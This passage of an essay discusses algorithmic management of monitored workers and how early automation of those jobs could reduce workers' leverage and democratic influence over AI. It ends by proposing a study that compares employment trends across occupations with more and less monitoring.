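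But software cannot always do the jobs it can measure. The scanner that records a picker's pace cannot lift an oddly shaped box. Karen Levy, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, points out that truck drivers also inspect their vehicles, secure loads, make repairs, talk to customers and handle paperwork. AI will probably take over motorway driving long before it can do all of these tasks. Some monitored workers might therefore spend many years working alongside machines that do the easier parts of their job, while software continues to time them on the rest.

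If jobs were automated early, fewer people would work under scoring systems, so there would be less habituation and less damage to political participation, especially if displaced workers found jobs in which they had more say. But workers would also lose leverage sooner. A country could end up with almost no algorithmic management and still have weak democratic control over AI, because the people algorithms once managed would no longer have any work to withhold.

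To find out whether heavily monitored jobs disappear first, researchers could compare later changes in employment among occupations that had similar pay and training but different amounts of monitoring in 2024 or 2025. If the more heavily monitored occupations shrank no faster than the others, many people would probably still work under algorithmic management, and its effects on habits and political participation would deserve more attention. If they shrank much faster, laws about scores and idle time would soon cover few people, and the remaining question would be how displaced workers could influence an economy that no longer employed them.
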